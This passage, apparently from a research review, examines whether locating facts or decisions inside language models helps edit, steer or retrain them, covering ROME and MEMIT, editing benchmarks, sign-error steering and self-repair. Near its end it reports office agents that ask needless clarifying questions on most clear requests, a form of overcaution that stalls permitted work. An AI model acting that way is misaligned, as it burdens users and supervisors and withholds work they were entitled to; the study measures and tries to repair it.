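tracing effect = (p restored − p noised) / (p clean − p noised)

This is the scale used earlier for activation patching, with p, the probability of the true answer, in place of a difference between logits. In practice they restored five neighbouring MLP layers at a time and kept the largest effect over all tokens. They then edited the fact at that layer and measured how far the probability of the new, false answer rose as a share of the most it could have risen:

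rewrite score = (p after − p before) / (1 − p before)

At layer 6, the standard layer for a ROME edit in GPT-J, the correlation between how strongly tracing located a fact there and how well the edit worked was −0.13. Facts located more strongly at that layer were, if anything, slightly harder to rewrite there. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. ROME and MEMIT usually edit layers 4 to 9, and the edits worked even though tracing placed many of the facts outside that range.

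Hase and colleagues also measured how much of the variation in rewrite scores the choice of layer and the tracing effect could explain. The choice of layer alone gave an R² of 0.947, where 1 would be a perfect prediction. The tracing effect alone gave 0.016, and both together gave 0.948. ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer they tried except the last, so much of the variation must come from edits failing at that one layer, which leaves little for tracing to explain. Still, the result held when they scored edits on paraphrases and neighbouring subjects, and when they changed the model, the dataset and the method of localisation.

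Perhaps inserting a false fact was simply the wrong task. They therefore tried four variants, each closer in some way to what tracing does. For a prompt about where the Autonomous University of Madrid is located, the five tasks were:

- **Error injection** (the original task): make the model say "Sweden".
- **Tracing reversal**: make it give whatever answer it gave when noise hid the subject.
- **Fact erasure**: make "Spain" less probable.
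- **Fact amplification**: make "Spain" more probable.
- **Fact forcing**: make it say "Spain" even when noise hides the subject.

The researchers tested all five tasks with ROME, MEMIT and two kinds of fine-tuning. Once they accounted for the layer being edited, tracing never explained more than a further 3.2% of the variation in editing success. It explained the most in fact forcing with fine-tuning, where it added about 3%, compared with 1.5% in the other experiments. That relationship was statistically significant, but fact forcing has little practical use. Even there, an editor would have had better results by ignoring the trace and always choosing an early or middle layer.

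Tracing is still of some use. As Hase and colleagues acknowledge, it drew attention to the subject's last token, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens. But it doesn't show which layer to edit for a given fact. Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a fact and only some happen to, so that an edit in one layer can override information that the model gathers in others.

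### A pathway the model did not use

Later in 2023, Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda gave a more specific explanation in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* They argued that changing a direction inside a network can produce the right output through a pathway that is normally inactive.

For example, suppose a toy network turns an input x into three internal numbers, (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second number plus the third. Its output is always x. The first number matches the input but does not affect the output. The second would affect the output if it changed, but it is always zero, so the output comes entirely from the third.

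The network produces (1, 0, 1) on x = 1 and (5, 0, 5) on x = 5. Suppose a researcher patches the first run with the second run's value along the direction halfway between the first two numbers. This adds 2 to each of them, giving (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as for an input of 5. The researcher could easily conclude that the network stores its input in this direction. But the third number still holds the old value. The patch took its information from the first number, which doesn't affect the output, and changed the output through the second, which is normally 0.

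Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in real models, including in how they recall facts, and connected it to rank-one editing. Patching one direction in an MLP's activations adds a multiple of a fixed vector to the MLP's output, and a rank-one edit to W can make the same change. An edit can therefore succeed at a layer that contributes little to recalling the fact, which would explain Hase's result.

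That is not necessarily a problem for someone who only wants to change the answer to one question. It matters more for reliability, because the old information may still be in the network, which may use it when given a different prompt.

### Tests closer to ordinary use

By 2025, papers on fact editing routinely reported success rates near 100%. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether editing could correct mistakes that models really make. Their benchmark, QAEdit, contains 19,249 questions from three existing collections. They took the questions a model got wrong, edited in the right answers, and asked them again.

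Yang and colleagues found that edits to Llama-2-7b-chat succeeded 38.5% of the time on average across six editing methods, compared with about 96% in the usual tests. Their questions were somewhat harder than those in older benchmarks, but most of the gap came from the scoring. Earlier tests often fed the model the correct answer one token at a time and asked it to predict only the next one, so an early mistake couldn't affect the rest. They also cut off the output at the length of the correct answer. Yang and colleagues let the models write until they stopped, and used another language model to judge the result. When asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, one edited model answered "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" and then kept repeating the name.

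The average of 38.5% includes two methods that did very badly, and ROME and MEMIT did better than that. So did FT-M, a simple form of fine-tuning that trains one part of the model on the new answer. The table gives each method's success on QAEdit after a single edit, and then after 1,000 edits made one after another:

| Method | Llama-2-7b-chat | Mistral-7b | Llama-3-8b |
|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 61.1% → 53.1% | 56.2% → 45.4% | 56.0% → 22.9% |
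| ROME | 58.5% → 0.1% | 55.5% → 0.1% | 69.1% → 0.1% |
| MEMIT | 55.2% → 0.2% | 56.3% → 0.2% | 64.9% → 0.0% |

For single edits, neither approach was clearly better. ROME was well ahead on Llama-3-8b, while FT-M did better on rephrased questions in all three models. After 1,000 edits, ROME and MEMIT had stopped working altogether. FT-M still got 40.5% right on average, but it had damaged the rest of each model too badly for a developer to use it. On a measure of how many answers to unrelated questions stay the same, FT-M scored 20.4% on Mistral-7b, 7.2% on Llama-2-7b-chat and 0.4% on Llama-3-8b.

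### "Is not English"

A model that has learned a new fact should also distinguish that fact from its negation. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* by using the word "not" in prompts. In one example, an edit changes the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux to English. The edited model should then complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" with "English", but should not do the same after "is not".

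They tested nine methods descended from ROME on two models and four datasets, usually making 2,000 edits in batches of 100. For each fact they tried all four combinations of editing with "is" or "is not" and then asking with "is" or "is not". The table gives the percentage of cases in which Llama-3-8B-Instruct, edited with MEMIT, produced the edited answer ("English" in the example):

| Dataset | Edit "is", ask "is" | Edit "is", ask "is not" | Edit "is not", ask "is not" | Edit "is not", ask "is" |
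|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-CounterFact | 98.2 | 69.4 | 97.8 | 81.5 |
| ZsRE | 95.5 | 87.0 | 94.8 | 83.5 |
| MQuAKE | 96.7 | 60.0 | 95.6 | 79.0 |
| Wiki-CounterFact | 77.5 | 6.2 | 73.7 | 43.6 |

The edited answer is wrong in the second and fourth columns of figures, but on three of the datasets the model still gave it most of the time. Liu and colleagues compare the edits to adversarial attacks, in which an imperceptible change to a picture makes a classifier mislabel it. They argue that an editing method that searches only for the smallest change that produces "English" will find a shortcut from "Darrieux" to "English" and ignore the words in between.

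That outcome is quite predictable from the design of these edits. A GPT-style model reads from left to right, so its state at "Darrieux" depends only on the words up to that point, which are the same in the "is" and "is not" prompts. The edit therefore writes the same value in both cases. The word "not" can only affect later computation, and the edit does nothing to make that computation respond to it. Here, understanding the mechanism helps predict a failure of the editing method that came from that understanding.

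However, Liu and colleagues report no figures for fine-tuning or for unedited models, which may also handle "not" badly, so their test can't show that the problem is specific to located edits. Their claim that every method collapses on every dataset also doesn't hold for Wiki-CounterFact, where the edited answer followed "is not" in only 6.2% of cases.

### Thousands of edits

Some of the same researchers have since worked on preventing the collapse after many edits (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*). MEMIT can edit 10,000 facts at once, but fails when they arrive one by one. In the simplest sequential methods, each edit protects the model's original knowledge but not the earlier edits. Liu's group proved that in the worst case the size of the weights then grows in proportion to the number of edits. If each edit also protects the earlier ones, the size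 grows only with the logarithm of that number.

Their own method avoids piling one edit on top of another. It always starts from the original weights W₀ and keeps two running totals:

W after all edits so far = W₀ + BA⁻¹

The total A adds up kkᵀ for every new key, together with a term for the keys of ordinary text. The total B adds up (v − W₀k)kᵀ, where v is the new value for each key. A new fact adds one term to each. The result is the same as if the editor had received all the facts at once, and the size of the weights stays below a fixed limit. (The guarantee holds for a single layer, or for several layers that the editor treats independently.)

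With 10,000 single edits to Qwen3-8B, the MEMIT version of this method behaved as follows on CounterFact:

| | After 1,000 edits | After 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|
| New answer is the model's top choice | 98.8% | 91.3% |
| Same, on paraphrases | 54.4% | 49.0% |
| Original answer kept on unrelated prompts | 11.3% | 8.8% |
| MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 72.5% | 70.5% |

Paraphrase scores were much higher on ZsRE, an older set of questions, at 84.5% after 10,000 edits. Scores on unrelated prompts were low partly because the measure is very strict. On Llama-3-8B, even editors that leave the original weights alone scored only about 21.6% on it, and a version of the new method scored 20.8%.

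This is a real advance over methods that failed within a few hundred or a few thousand edits. But the tests cover the new answer, paraphrases, unrelated prompts and general language ability, and don't include the "is not" test. They also check which answer the model finds most probable instead of letting it write freely, as QAEdit does. Liu and colleagues list superficial editing, which changes the output without giving the model knowledge it can use, as an open problem.

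They compared their method with fine-tuning, which scored zero after only 300 edits. But they fine-tuned by training a fresh LoRA (a small low-rank addition to the weights) on each fact in turn and merging it into the model before starting the next. Earlier work had already given good reason to think this is the wrong way to fine-tune. In *Model Editing by Standard Fine-Tuning* (2024), Gangadhar and Stratos had shown that, with two small changes, ordinary fine-tuning could match or beat specialised editors when inserting many facts at once. One of the changes was to train only on the tokens of the new answer.

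A year later, part of the team behind QAEdit explained in *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) why earlier comparisons had made fine-tuning look so weak. They say researchers had trained the model on one fact until it memorised it, then moved to the next, so later facts overwrote earlier ones. Ordinary fine-tuning instead passes through the whole set several times. That change alone raised FT-M's success on 1,000 ZsRE facts from 75.3% to 99.7% on Llama-3-8B and from 41.1% to 100% on Mistral-7B. Updating on several facts at a time, rather than one, then did much to preserve the model's general abilities.

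They also tested where to fine-tune. In Llama-3-8B they tried 160 places (five parts in each of 32 layers), and the model could learn the new facts at almost any of them. The places differed in their side effects and in how well the model handled paraphrases. They chose the output matrix of the MLP in layer 6 for Qwen2.5-7B and in layer 22 for Llama-3-8B, which is well above the early and middle layers used by editors that first locate a fact. They found the best layer by trying them all, which fits Hase's result. Training the whole model, or several layers together, did poorly, so it is useful to confine the change to a small part of the network, even if tracing is a poor way to choose that part. The most dependable results came from the same type of matrix that ROME edits.

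After the resulting method edited 3,000 ZsRE facts in Llama-3-8B, the model got 99.0% of the new answers right when it wrote freely. The figure was 64.5% with AlphaEdit, a successor to MEMIT that tries to leave existing knowledge untouched, and 26.2% with MEMIT. The fine-tuned model scored 57.0 on a set of general tests, almost the same as the original's 57.3. The method inserted 100,000 facts into a 72-billion-parameter model with 99.8% success, but only 57.6% on paraphrases. That model's score for general abilities fell from 64.8 to 62.5.

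Fine-tuning was weaker on CounterFact's paraphrases, which put irrelevant text before the question. It scored 33.2% on Llama-3-8B, compared with 39.9% for AlphaEdit, and 11.8% on Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 40.9% for MEMIT. MEMIT and AlphaEdit train with random text before the prompt, and Yang and colleagues report that fine-tuning outperforms both when it also trains with random text there.

Neither comparison is quite fair, because neither tested the best version of each approach. Yang's group let fine-tuning go over all the facts repeatedly, while the editors that locate facts first received them in sequence, a handicap that the 2026 method removes. Liu's group gave their own method the benefit of every earlier edit but made fine-tuning learn one fact at a time. Still, fine-tuning has handled ten times as many facts under stricter scoring, so there is no good evidence that locating a fact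 first makes it easier to change reliably.

### Facts that follow from other facts

Changing one fact should change others. If the Space Needle is in Paris, a list of Seattle landmarks should no longer include it, and a visitor would need to speak French rather than English. Meng and colleagues found that an edit does not produce even the simplest of these changes. GPT stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", and changing both takes two edits. This is also a result of ROME's design, which attaches the new value to the key for "Space Needle". A prompt that starts from Seattle doesn't contain those words.

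An edited model may fail to apply even the edited fact when the question takes a different form. Liu and colleagues asked edited models whether statements such as "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English" were true or false. After MEMIT edits on Multi-CounterFact, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct completed the original sentence with the new answer 93.4% of the time, but its accuracy on the true-or-false version was only 37.3%. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the figures were 98.2% and 64.6%. The researchers excluded facts that a model had called true both before and after the edit, so the true-or-false figures mostly reflect how often the edit changed the model's judgement.

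They also cite two other studies from 2025. One found that carefully chosen prompts can bring back the original answer, and the other that edited models often fail on questions that require combining several facts. Most of the large-scale tests don't measure this kind of reasoning. Yang and colleagues deliberately left it out of QAEdit, and the fine-tuning that inserted 100,000 facts was tested mainly on direct questions, rephrasings and general ability. Its near-perfect scores are therefore weak evidence that a model can reason from what it has been taught.

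## Reversing a wrong sign in a calculation

A stored fact can be worded in many ways and has many consequences, so it is hard to say what a successful edit should change. A plus or minus sign in a calculation is a much simpler target. Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026), in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, studied language models that write one wrong sign partway through a long calculation and compute correctly from there. Hase and colleagues had found that locating a fact doesn't show which layer's weights to edit. Agarwal and colleagues asked a similar question about steering, namely whether the same change to activations would reverse a sign in two models that write it in the same part of the network.

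### One wrong minus

In one case Qwen-2.5-72B had to find the determinant of a 4×4 matrix, a single number calculated from the matrix's 16 entries. The usual method multiplies each entry a in the top row by the determinant M of a smaller matrix, then combines the four products with alternating signs:

determinant = a₁M₁ − a₂M₂ + a₃M₃ − a₄M₄

The correct sum was 345 − 160 − 120 + 18 = 83. Qwen's only mistake was putting a minus before the third term instead of a plus. Since a₃M₃ was −4 × 30 = −120, the minus turned it into +120, and Qwen answered 323.

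The second task was integration by parts, which uses the rule ∫u dv = uv − ∫v du. Each use of the rule introduces another minus sign, so there are many chances to omit one.

Agarwal and colleagues gave both tasks to five open-weight models: Gemma-3-27B, Mistral-Small-24B, Phi-4 (14 billion parameters), Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen-2.5-72B. The models gave about 18,000 answers, and the researchers kept those in which the first incorrect value was wrong only in its sign. Language models did most of this sorting, and people decided the ambiguous cases. Adding correct solutions for comparison brought the set to 3,253 cases. The researchers used 1,000 of these to choose the layers, the direction to subtract and the pass marks for their predictions. They kept the other 2,253 for testing, and recorded up to six predictions per model before scoring that model's test cases.

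Every measurement uses replay, in which the researchers feed the model its own written solution up to the token just before the sign and check which sign it predicts next.

### When the sign appears

To see when the model settles on a sign, they used the logit lens, which converts the residual stream after each layer directly into logits, skipping the remaining layers. The sign's lead at a given layer is the logit of the sign the model eventually wrote minus the logit of the other sign.

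In the example above, the minus leads by 4.82 before any layer has run, because Qwen's stored vector for the preceding token, a closing bracket, happens to favour a minus. The lead then falls below zero in the middle of the network and becomes permanently positive only in the last 5% of the layers.

Most errors in every model followed this late pattern, with the lead peaking in the last quarter of the network for 72% to 97% of determinant errors and 70% to 100% of integration errors, depending on the model. The lead usually peaked late for correct signs too, so the timing has little to do with whether the model makes a mistake. The main exception was Gemma, where the lead peaked late for only 36% of correct determinant signs.

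These percentages exclude cases where the final lead was below 2 logits, which removes more than half of Mistral-Small's determinant errors. Among all its held-out determinant errors, only 52% peaked late, compared with 95% after the exclusions. The lens also detects a preference only once it takes the form of output tokens. A model could compute the sign earlier in some other form, and the lens would still show the preference emerging late.

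### Fixed-sign and amplifying layers

Agarwal and colleagues estimated how much each layer contributes to the final lead. They subtracted the output weights for "+" from those for "−" to get a direction. The further a layer's output points along this direction, the more it raises minus relative to plus. In most of the models, a few late MLP layers made the largest contributions, such as layers 77 and 79 of Llama's 80.

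Two layers can make equally large contributions in different ways. A fixed-sign layer, which the researchers call a stamp, always pushes towards the same sign. An amplifier pushes towards whichever sign is already ahead. To tell them apart, the researchers compared cases where the model wrote a minus with cases where it wrote a plus. The table shows the average push, in logits, towards the sign the model wrote, for errors on determinants:

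| Layer | When the model wrote minus | When the model wrote plus | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, layer 75 | +1.74 | −0.72 | Fixed minus |
| Gemma, layer 58 | +2.18 | −0.98 | Fixed minus |
| Llama, layer 79 | +1.13 | +2.99 | Amplifier |
| Phi-4, layer 39 | +0.97 | +1.56 | Amplifier |
| Mistral-Small, layer 39 | +0.18 | −0.14 | Unclear |

A negative number in the third column means the layer pushed towards minus even though the model wrote a plus. Qwen can still write a plus because layer 77 pushes towards plus.

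None of the chosen layers always pushed towards plus. Agarwal and colleagues suggest this comes from ordinary mathematical writing, which marks negative numbers ("−67") but rarely positive ones. They haven't counted signs in any training data, but they found that layer 78 of Qwen pushed towards minus before the model had any chat training. About two-thirds of all errors were wrong minuses.

A layer's type can change with the task. Gemma's layer 58 acted as an amplifier on integrals and on correct determinants, so a label based on one set of cases may not hold for another.

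### Subtracting the minus direction

Since the fixed-sign layers all favoured minus, the researchers tried to turn wrong minuses into pluses. They changed the outputs of two late MLP layers in each model, at the token just before the sign. If r is the minus direction, scaled to length 1, and h is a layer's output, then

h becomes h − α(r·h)r

With α = 1, this is the same as removing a direction, as described earlier. With α = 3, the strongest setting in the main test, it reverses and doubles a layer's contribution, so a layer that had contributed 2 units towards minus now contributes 4 towards plus.

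These are the results on held-out cases at α = 3:

| Model | Wrong minuses reversed, determinants | Wrong minuses reversed, integrals | Right minuses reversed, determinants | Right minuses reversed, integrals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 42 of 121 (35%) | 13 of 14 (93%) | 74 of 76 (97%) | 1 of 1 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 39 of 114 (34%) | 39 of 56 (70%) | 53 of 90 (59%) | 71 of 91 (78%) |
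| Gemma-3-27B | 17 of 41 (41%) | 15 of 28 (54%) | 70 of 93 (75%) | 63 of 150 (42%) |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 6 of 25 (24%) | 10 of 25 (40%) | 49 of 123 (40%) | 0 of 50 |
| Phi-4 | 5 of 122 (4%) | 3 of 68 (4%) | 2 of 137 (1%) | 0 of 93 |

The effect depends on which direction is subtracted and from which layers. Random directions of the same size reversed only 1 of 923 wrong minuses, including the discovery cases, and subtracting the minus direction from single layers in the middle of the network did almost nothing at the usual doses. But the best result comes from a very small group. The same edit reversed 8 of the 12 discovery cases for Llama on integrals. Nine of Llama's 42 reversals on determinants made things worse, because the model already favoured the right sign on replay.

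The damage to correct answers is the more serious problem. On determinants, the edit reversed 97% of Llama's correct minus signs and only 35% of its wrong ones. The direction represents "minus" but not whether the minus is correct, so an operator would have to know which sign was wrong before using it. Qwen did better on integrals, where the edit reversed 10 of 25 wrong minus signs and none of the 50 correct ones, but that result comes from one small group.

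The type of layer helped predict what the edit would do to pluses. Qwen's layer always pushes towards minus, so reversing it should strengthen a plus, and the edit changed none of Qwen's 104 wrong pluses to minus. Llama's layer is an amplifier, so reversing it should weaken a plus, and the edit changed 29 of Llama's 68 wrong pluses to minus. The same reasoning suggests that the edit should also have changed some of Llama's correct pluses, but all 72 stayed plus.

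In another experiment, Agarwal and colleagues used activation patching to copy average activations from correct solutions into wrong ones. When the correct solutions had the same sign as the wrong ones, patching Llama's layer 79 repaired only 8 of 189 errors. The layers seem to write a minus in much the same way whether or not it is correct. The researchers had found where the models write the sign, but not why Qwen lost track of the alternating pattern.

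### The predictions

The researchers scored 29 predictions, and 23 passed. Four of the six failures were near-misses for Gemma, because the layers chosen from the discovery cases were not the strongest. Mistral-Small narrowly missed a timing threshold on integrals. Qwen failed more clearly, because at the chosen layers the minus cases and the plus cases each fell on the opposite side of the direction from the one predicted.

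The 23 passes include Llama's steering test, which the researchers added later and label exploratory. The paper lists the Gemma layers the researchers fixed in advance as 55 and 58 in one place and 58 and 60 in another, so Gemma's steering results are weaker confirmation.

The prediction that steering would fail in Phi-4 was correct. But the pass marks came from the discovery cases, so this result shows that Phi-4's resistance was repeatable, not that anyone could have predicted it from the location of the sign.

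### Why Phi-4 resisted

By the study's measure, the sign was better located in Phi-4 than in any other model. The lead peaked in the last quarter of the network in 97% of Phi-4's determinant errors and all of its integral errors, but the edit reversed only about 4% of its wrong minus signs.

One reason is that the wrong sign had a large lead on determinants, with a median of 17.8 logits in the discovery cases, compared with less than 8 in the other four models. The edit cut the lead by about 42%, which takes 17.8 down to roughly 10 and leaves the wrong minus sign well ahead. It reversed only two discovery cases, the ones with the smallest leads (3.5 and 3.75 logits).

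The other reason is redundancy, since about 15 of Phi-4's MLP layers help to write the sign. The two steered layers supplied 19% of the MLPs' total push towards it, or about 15% of the total push once attention is included. An edit with α = 3 removes three times their contribution, so it should cut the total push by roughly 45%, close to the measured 42%.

How the wrong sign's lead is spread across layers matters as well as its size. In Llama, wrong signs on held-out integrals led by 14.6 logits on average, not far below Phi-4's figure, yet the edit reversed 13 of 14 wrong minuses. Ablating five of Llama's layers together cut that lead by 7.1 logits, whereas ablating all 15 of the layers with the most credit in Phi-4 cut its lead on determinants by only 1.3 logits.

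In Phi-4, an edit to layer 39 did reverse 29 of 40 errors on integrals when α was 12. But the average push at that strength was larger than the largest lead in the group, so the edit was overpowering the model.

Phi-4's circuit was probably not as well located as the others, though. The study scored localisation by how many errors peaked in the last quarter of the network, which in Phi-4 contains ten layers. When the researchers ablated the five layers they had picked out, the lead on held-out determinants fell by 0.19 logits. Ablating random sets of five layers lowered it by 2.7 on average, across forty sets. The study had found the right depth but no small set of layers responsible for the sign. Under a stricter measure, based on how few layers account for most of the effect, Phi-4's circuit would have counted as poorly located, which might have predicted the failure.

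### How later layers compensate

Ablating 15 layers barely weakened the sign, which is odd because those layers seemed to produce it. The method may partly explain this, since it replaced each layer's output with an average. Most of Phi-4's errors are wrong minuses, so an average over similar cases would still push towards minus. Agarwal and colleagues also point to self-repair by later layers.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter DeepMind model as it recalled facts. They measured how much each layer's own output raised the answer's logit, and how much the logit fell when they ablated the layer. The fall was usually smaller than the layer's own contribution. It should have been at least as large, because later layers may also need what the ablated layer supplied. When they ablated one attention layer, a later one contributed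 more to the answer, and late MLPs that normally lower the leading answer's logit lowered it less. In the middle of the network, these changes made up for about 70% of the loss.

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) found the same effect in several families of models for single attention heads and on ordinary text. They defined self-repair as the change in the answer's logit minus the change in the head's own contribution. If a head contributes 0.5 and the logit falls by only 0.2 without it, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Self-repair varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes a model did better without the head.

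Some of this compensation occurs because the model divides the residual stream by a measure of the stream's size before computing its logits. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the division scales up everything that remains. Suppose the answer's logit is 10, of which the head contributes 0.5, and the scaling adds 2%. Without the head, the logit is 9.5 × 1.02 = 9.69, a fall of 0.31 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate, very roughly, that this effect offsets 30% of a head's contribution.

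They also found neurons that normally cancel part of a head's output. If a head adds x to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7x, removing the head also stops the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3x.

Rushing and Nanda thought self-repair was too noisy to have a single explanation, but Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that this kind of cancellation explains it. They asked four models whether statements were true or false, and varied the signal in the one or two neurons that mattered most, from its normal strength through zero to its reverse. If a backup switched on when the signal disappeared, the contributions of later units should change suddenly. Instead, the contributions of 68 of the 81 later units they studied changed roughly linearly with the signal, and 52 of those units worked against the main signal even in the undisturbed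 model. Using the weights alone, they could rank the units fairly well by how strongly each would respond. This is evidence that knowing the mechanism can help predict the result of an ablation, though the researchers had chosen units whose output weights favoured words for truth or falsehood.

Cancellation between layers is also common in undisturbed models. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined seven model families in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*. In five of them, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had written. When the researchers doubled one layer's contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly. They suggest that this may be why steering often needs large doses. It doesn't explain Phi-4, however, because Microsoft's Phi models were one of the two families without the pattern.

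Self-repair may contribute to Phi-4's resistance, but the sign study can't distinguish it from redundancy, in which the remaining layers write the sign as before.

### What predicted success

The size of the lead and the number of layers that write it fit the steering results better than layer type does, though this explanation comes from five models and the detailed analysis of Phi-4 was exploratory. Depth in the network clearly did not predict which models would respond. The results also don't support Agarwal and colleagues' conclusion that subtraction works on fixed-sign layers and that amplifiers resist it. Llama's layer 79 is their clearest amplifier, yet Llama had the highest success rate on integrals. Qwen had the clearest fixed-sign layers but the lowest success rate on determinants apart from Phi-4.

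Testing a weak intervention may be more useful than knowing where a model stores information. *Predictive Memory Localization* (2026) describes attempts to steer information stored in language models. Knowing where the information was stored did little to improve predictions of whether steering would work, but the effects of weak steering predicted the effects of stronger steering well, including in other models. Such a test requires access to the model's activations but not an understanding of the circuit.

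The sign study also has no behavioural baseline. The minus direction comes directly from the output weights, so an operator might get a similar effect by lowering the logit of "−", without knowing which layers write that direction. Another obvious comparison is to ask the model to check its signs. Without these comparisons, the results can't show that finding the layers gave better control than a simpler method.

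Relying on replays also limits the results. The researchers knew where the wrong sign was, intervened only there, and judged success by which sign the model then favoured. When they let a few solutions continue after the edit, the results agreed with the replays, but at high doses the model often gave no readable final answer. They therefore could not measure at scale how often reversing a sign also corrects the final answer, which in Qwen's case would mean changing 323 to 83.

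## Retraining or editing only the located weights

Reversing a sign in one calculation doesn't change the model's weights, so the same mistake can come back in the next. A lasting repair has to change the weights, usually through fine-tuning. Knowing where a mistake arises could help if training only that part of the network fixed it without affecting anything else. For stored facts, researchers found the best layer to train by trying them all. Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026), in *Human Interventions as Labels*, tested the idea on a decision instead of a fact. They trained each of five models twice on the same corrections, once in only the located layers and once in every layer.

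### An agent that asks too many questions

Five models acted as simple office agents. Each received a one-line instruction and a workspace of three items, and had to either act or ask a question. Most of them asked which draft the user meant when told to ship the Sam draft, even though only one draft was addressed to Sam. Four of the models asked needless questions like this on 84% to 90% of clear requests, where only one item fitted, and the fifth, Phi-4, did so on 36%. Each clear request was paired with an identically worded one for which more than one item fitted, so that asking was the right response. A good repair therefore has to stop the needless questions while keeping the useful ones.

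A rule-based program that knew the right answers stood in for a human supervisor and supplied the corrections. Two human annotators largely agreed with its verdicts. To score a repair, the researchers simulated a second supervisor with limited attention, who watches only some episodes and watches less as trust grows:

burden = (W + 2I) / N

N is the number of episodes, W the number the supervisor watched, and I the number of interventions. In one run of 200 episodes with the original Phi-4, the supervisor watched 61 and intervened in 10, so the burden was (61 + 2 × 10)/200, or 0.405. Failures that nobody watched don't add to the burden, so the paper also counts total failures.

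To locate the decision, Zavattari and colleagues trained a probe at each layer to predict, just before the reply, whether the model would ask or act. They then pushed the activations along the probe's direction, well past the level typical of acting. At the best layer, which was 55% to 81% of the way through the network depending on the model, this turned 72% to 100% of the needless questions in held-out episodes into actions. Pushing only to the average level for acting worked in 75% of cases in Phi-4 but in 12% to 20% in the other models. Pushing along random directions had almost no effect, but this is a weak control because the procedure moved the activations very little along them.

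A second set of probes tested whether the model represented the request as ambiguous. Every model except Phi-4 represented clear requests as clear, even when it went on to ask a clarifying question. Shifting this representation in two of the models hardly changed whether they asked. Training these models to recognise ambiguity would therefore target a part that already works.

### Located layers against all layers

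Both versions of the training used LoRA, the small low-rank addition to the weights, with the same data and settings. In Qwen2.5-3B, the located version trained 3.3 million parameters in 8 of the 36 layers, and the other trained 15 million across all of them. The researchers set the pass marks beforehand. Interventions and burden each had to fall by at least half, the model could lose at most 10 of about 100 useful questions, and its score on a short test of general ability could drop by at most 5 points.

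| Model | Located layers only | All layers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Passed 3 of 3 runs | Failed 3 of 3: lost 14, 11 and 12 useful questions |
| Gemma-2-2B | Failed its only run: never asked | Passed its only run |
| OLMo-3-7B | Failed 3 of 3: lost 15, 12 and 12 useful questions | Passed 3 of 3 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | Failed 3 of 3: lost 51, 92 and 81 useful questions | Passed 2 of 3 |
| Phi-4 | Passed 1 of 3 | Passed 3 of 3 |

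Training the located layers passed 4 of 13 runs, against 9 of 13 for training all of them.

Qwen is the exception, but someone comparing only the burden scores would have chosen the worse repair. Training the located layers reduced the burden from between 1.40 and 1.54 in the original model to 0.225, and training all layers reduced it to 0.205. The model trained on all layers failed because it also stopped asking questions it needed to ask. In 9 to 15 of every 100 episodes, it also repeated a question the user had already answered, which the original model did not do.

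Training only the located weights taught Gemma and Nemo a cruder rule than the corrections called for. Gemma acted on all 200 requests, clear or not. A band of three trainable layers was too narrow for Gemma to learn the corrections at all, and with a band of 8 to 12 it learned never to ask. It learned to ask about ambiguous requests only when the band reached 18 of its 26 layers, or 69% of the network's depth.

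Even the Qwen result doesn't quite show that training the right layers mattered, because the two versions differ in both how many layers were trained and which ones. Training eight layers elsewhere in Qwen would show whether the number of layers or their location made the difference.

### Two rules that failed

After testing Qwen and Gemma, Zavattari and colleagues thought they could predict when located training would work, but their rule failed on OLMo. They had compared the direction for asking with a "style" direction, found by instructing the model always to ask or never to ask. The two were nearly unrelated in Qwen (a cosine of 0.12) and overlapped a good deal in Gemma (0.52), which suggested that a narrow edit might work only when the decision is separate from style. OLMo's cosine was 0.07, yet located training failed and training all layers passed, the opposite of what the rule predicted.

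They then proposed a new rule, that located training fails when the best layer is near the middle of the network, as it was in OLMo. Both rules correctly predicted failure for Nemo. For Phi-4, the old rule predicted a full pass, and the new one predicted that the model would lose too many useful questions. In the first run Phi-4 lost only nine useful questions, but its burden fell by just 28%, so neither rule was right. The researchers had agreed beforehand on when to stop, and they did not propose a third rule.

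Two later runs on Phi-4 suggest that a single run could not have shown which rule was better. The model lost 11 useful questions in one run, as the newer rule had predicted, and passed every test in the other, as the older rule had predicted. Phi-4's initial burden was also low and consisted mostly of watching, so a few episodes could change the percentage a lot. Total failures fell by at least 61% in all three runs.

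The study also tried steering without any retraining. A gate switched the steering on only when the probes showed that the request was clear and the model was about to ask. In Qwen, total failures fell from 86–95 per 200 episodes to 16–24, but the model also asked two to four fewer useful questions. The burden was 0.385 on the scenarios used for the comparison above, higher than after either kind of training. Adding an instruction to the prompt not to ask unnecessary questions made things slightly or clearly worse in all three runs, with interventions rising from 67 to 80 in the worst. Steering therefore beat the behavioural baseline, but the baseline was weak because it consisted of a single short instruction.

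Changing the prompt was enough to fix a different failure. In 45% to 67% of episodes, three models repeated a question after receiving the answer. The prompt had left out the agent's earlier question, so the agent had no record of having asked it. When the researchers added the question, the repetition disappeared in both models they tested.

### Circuits move during training

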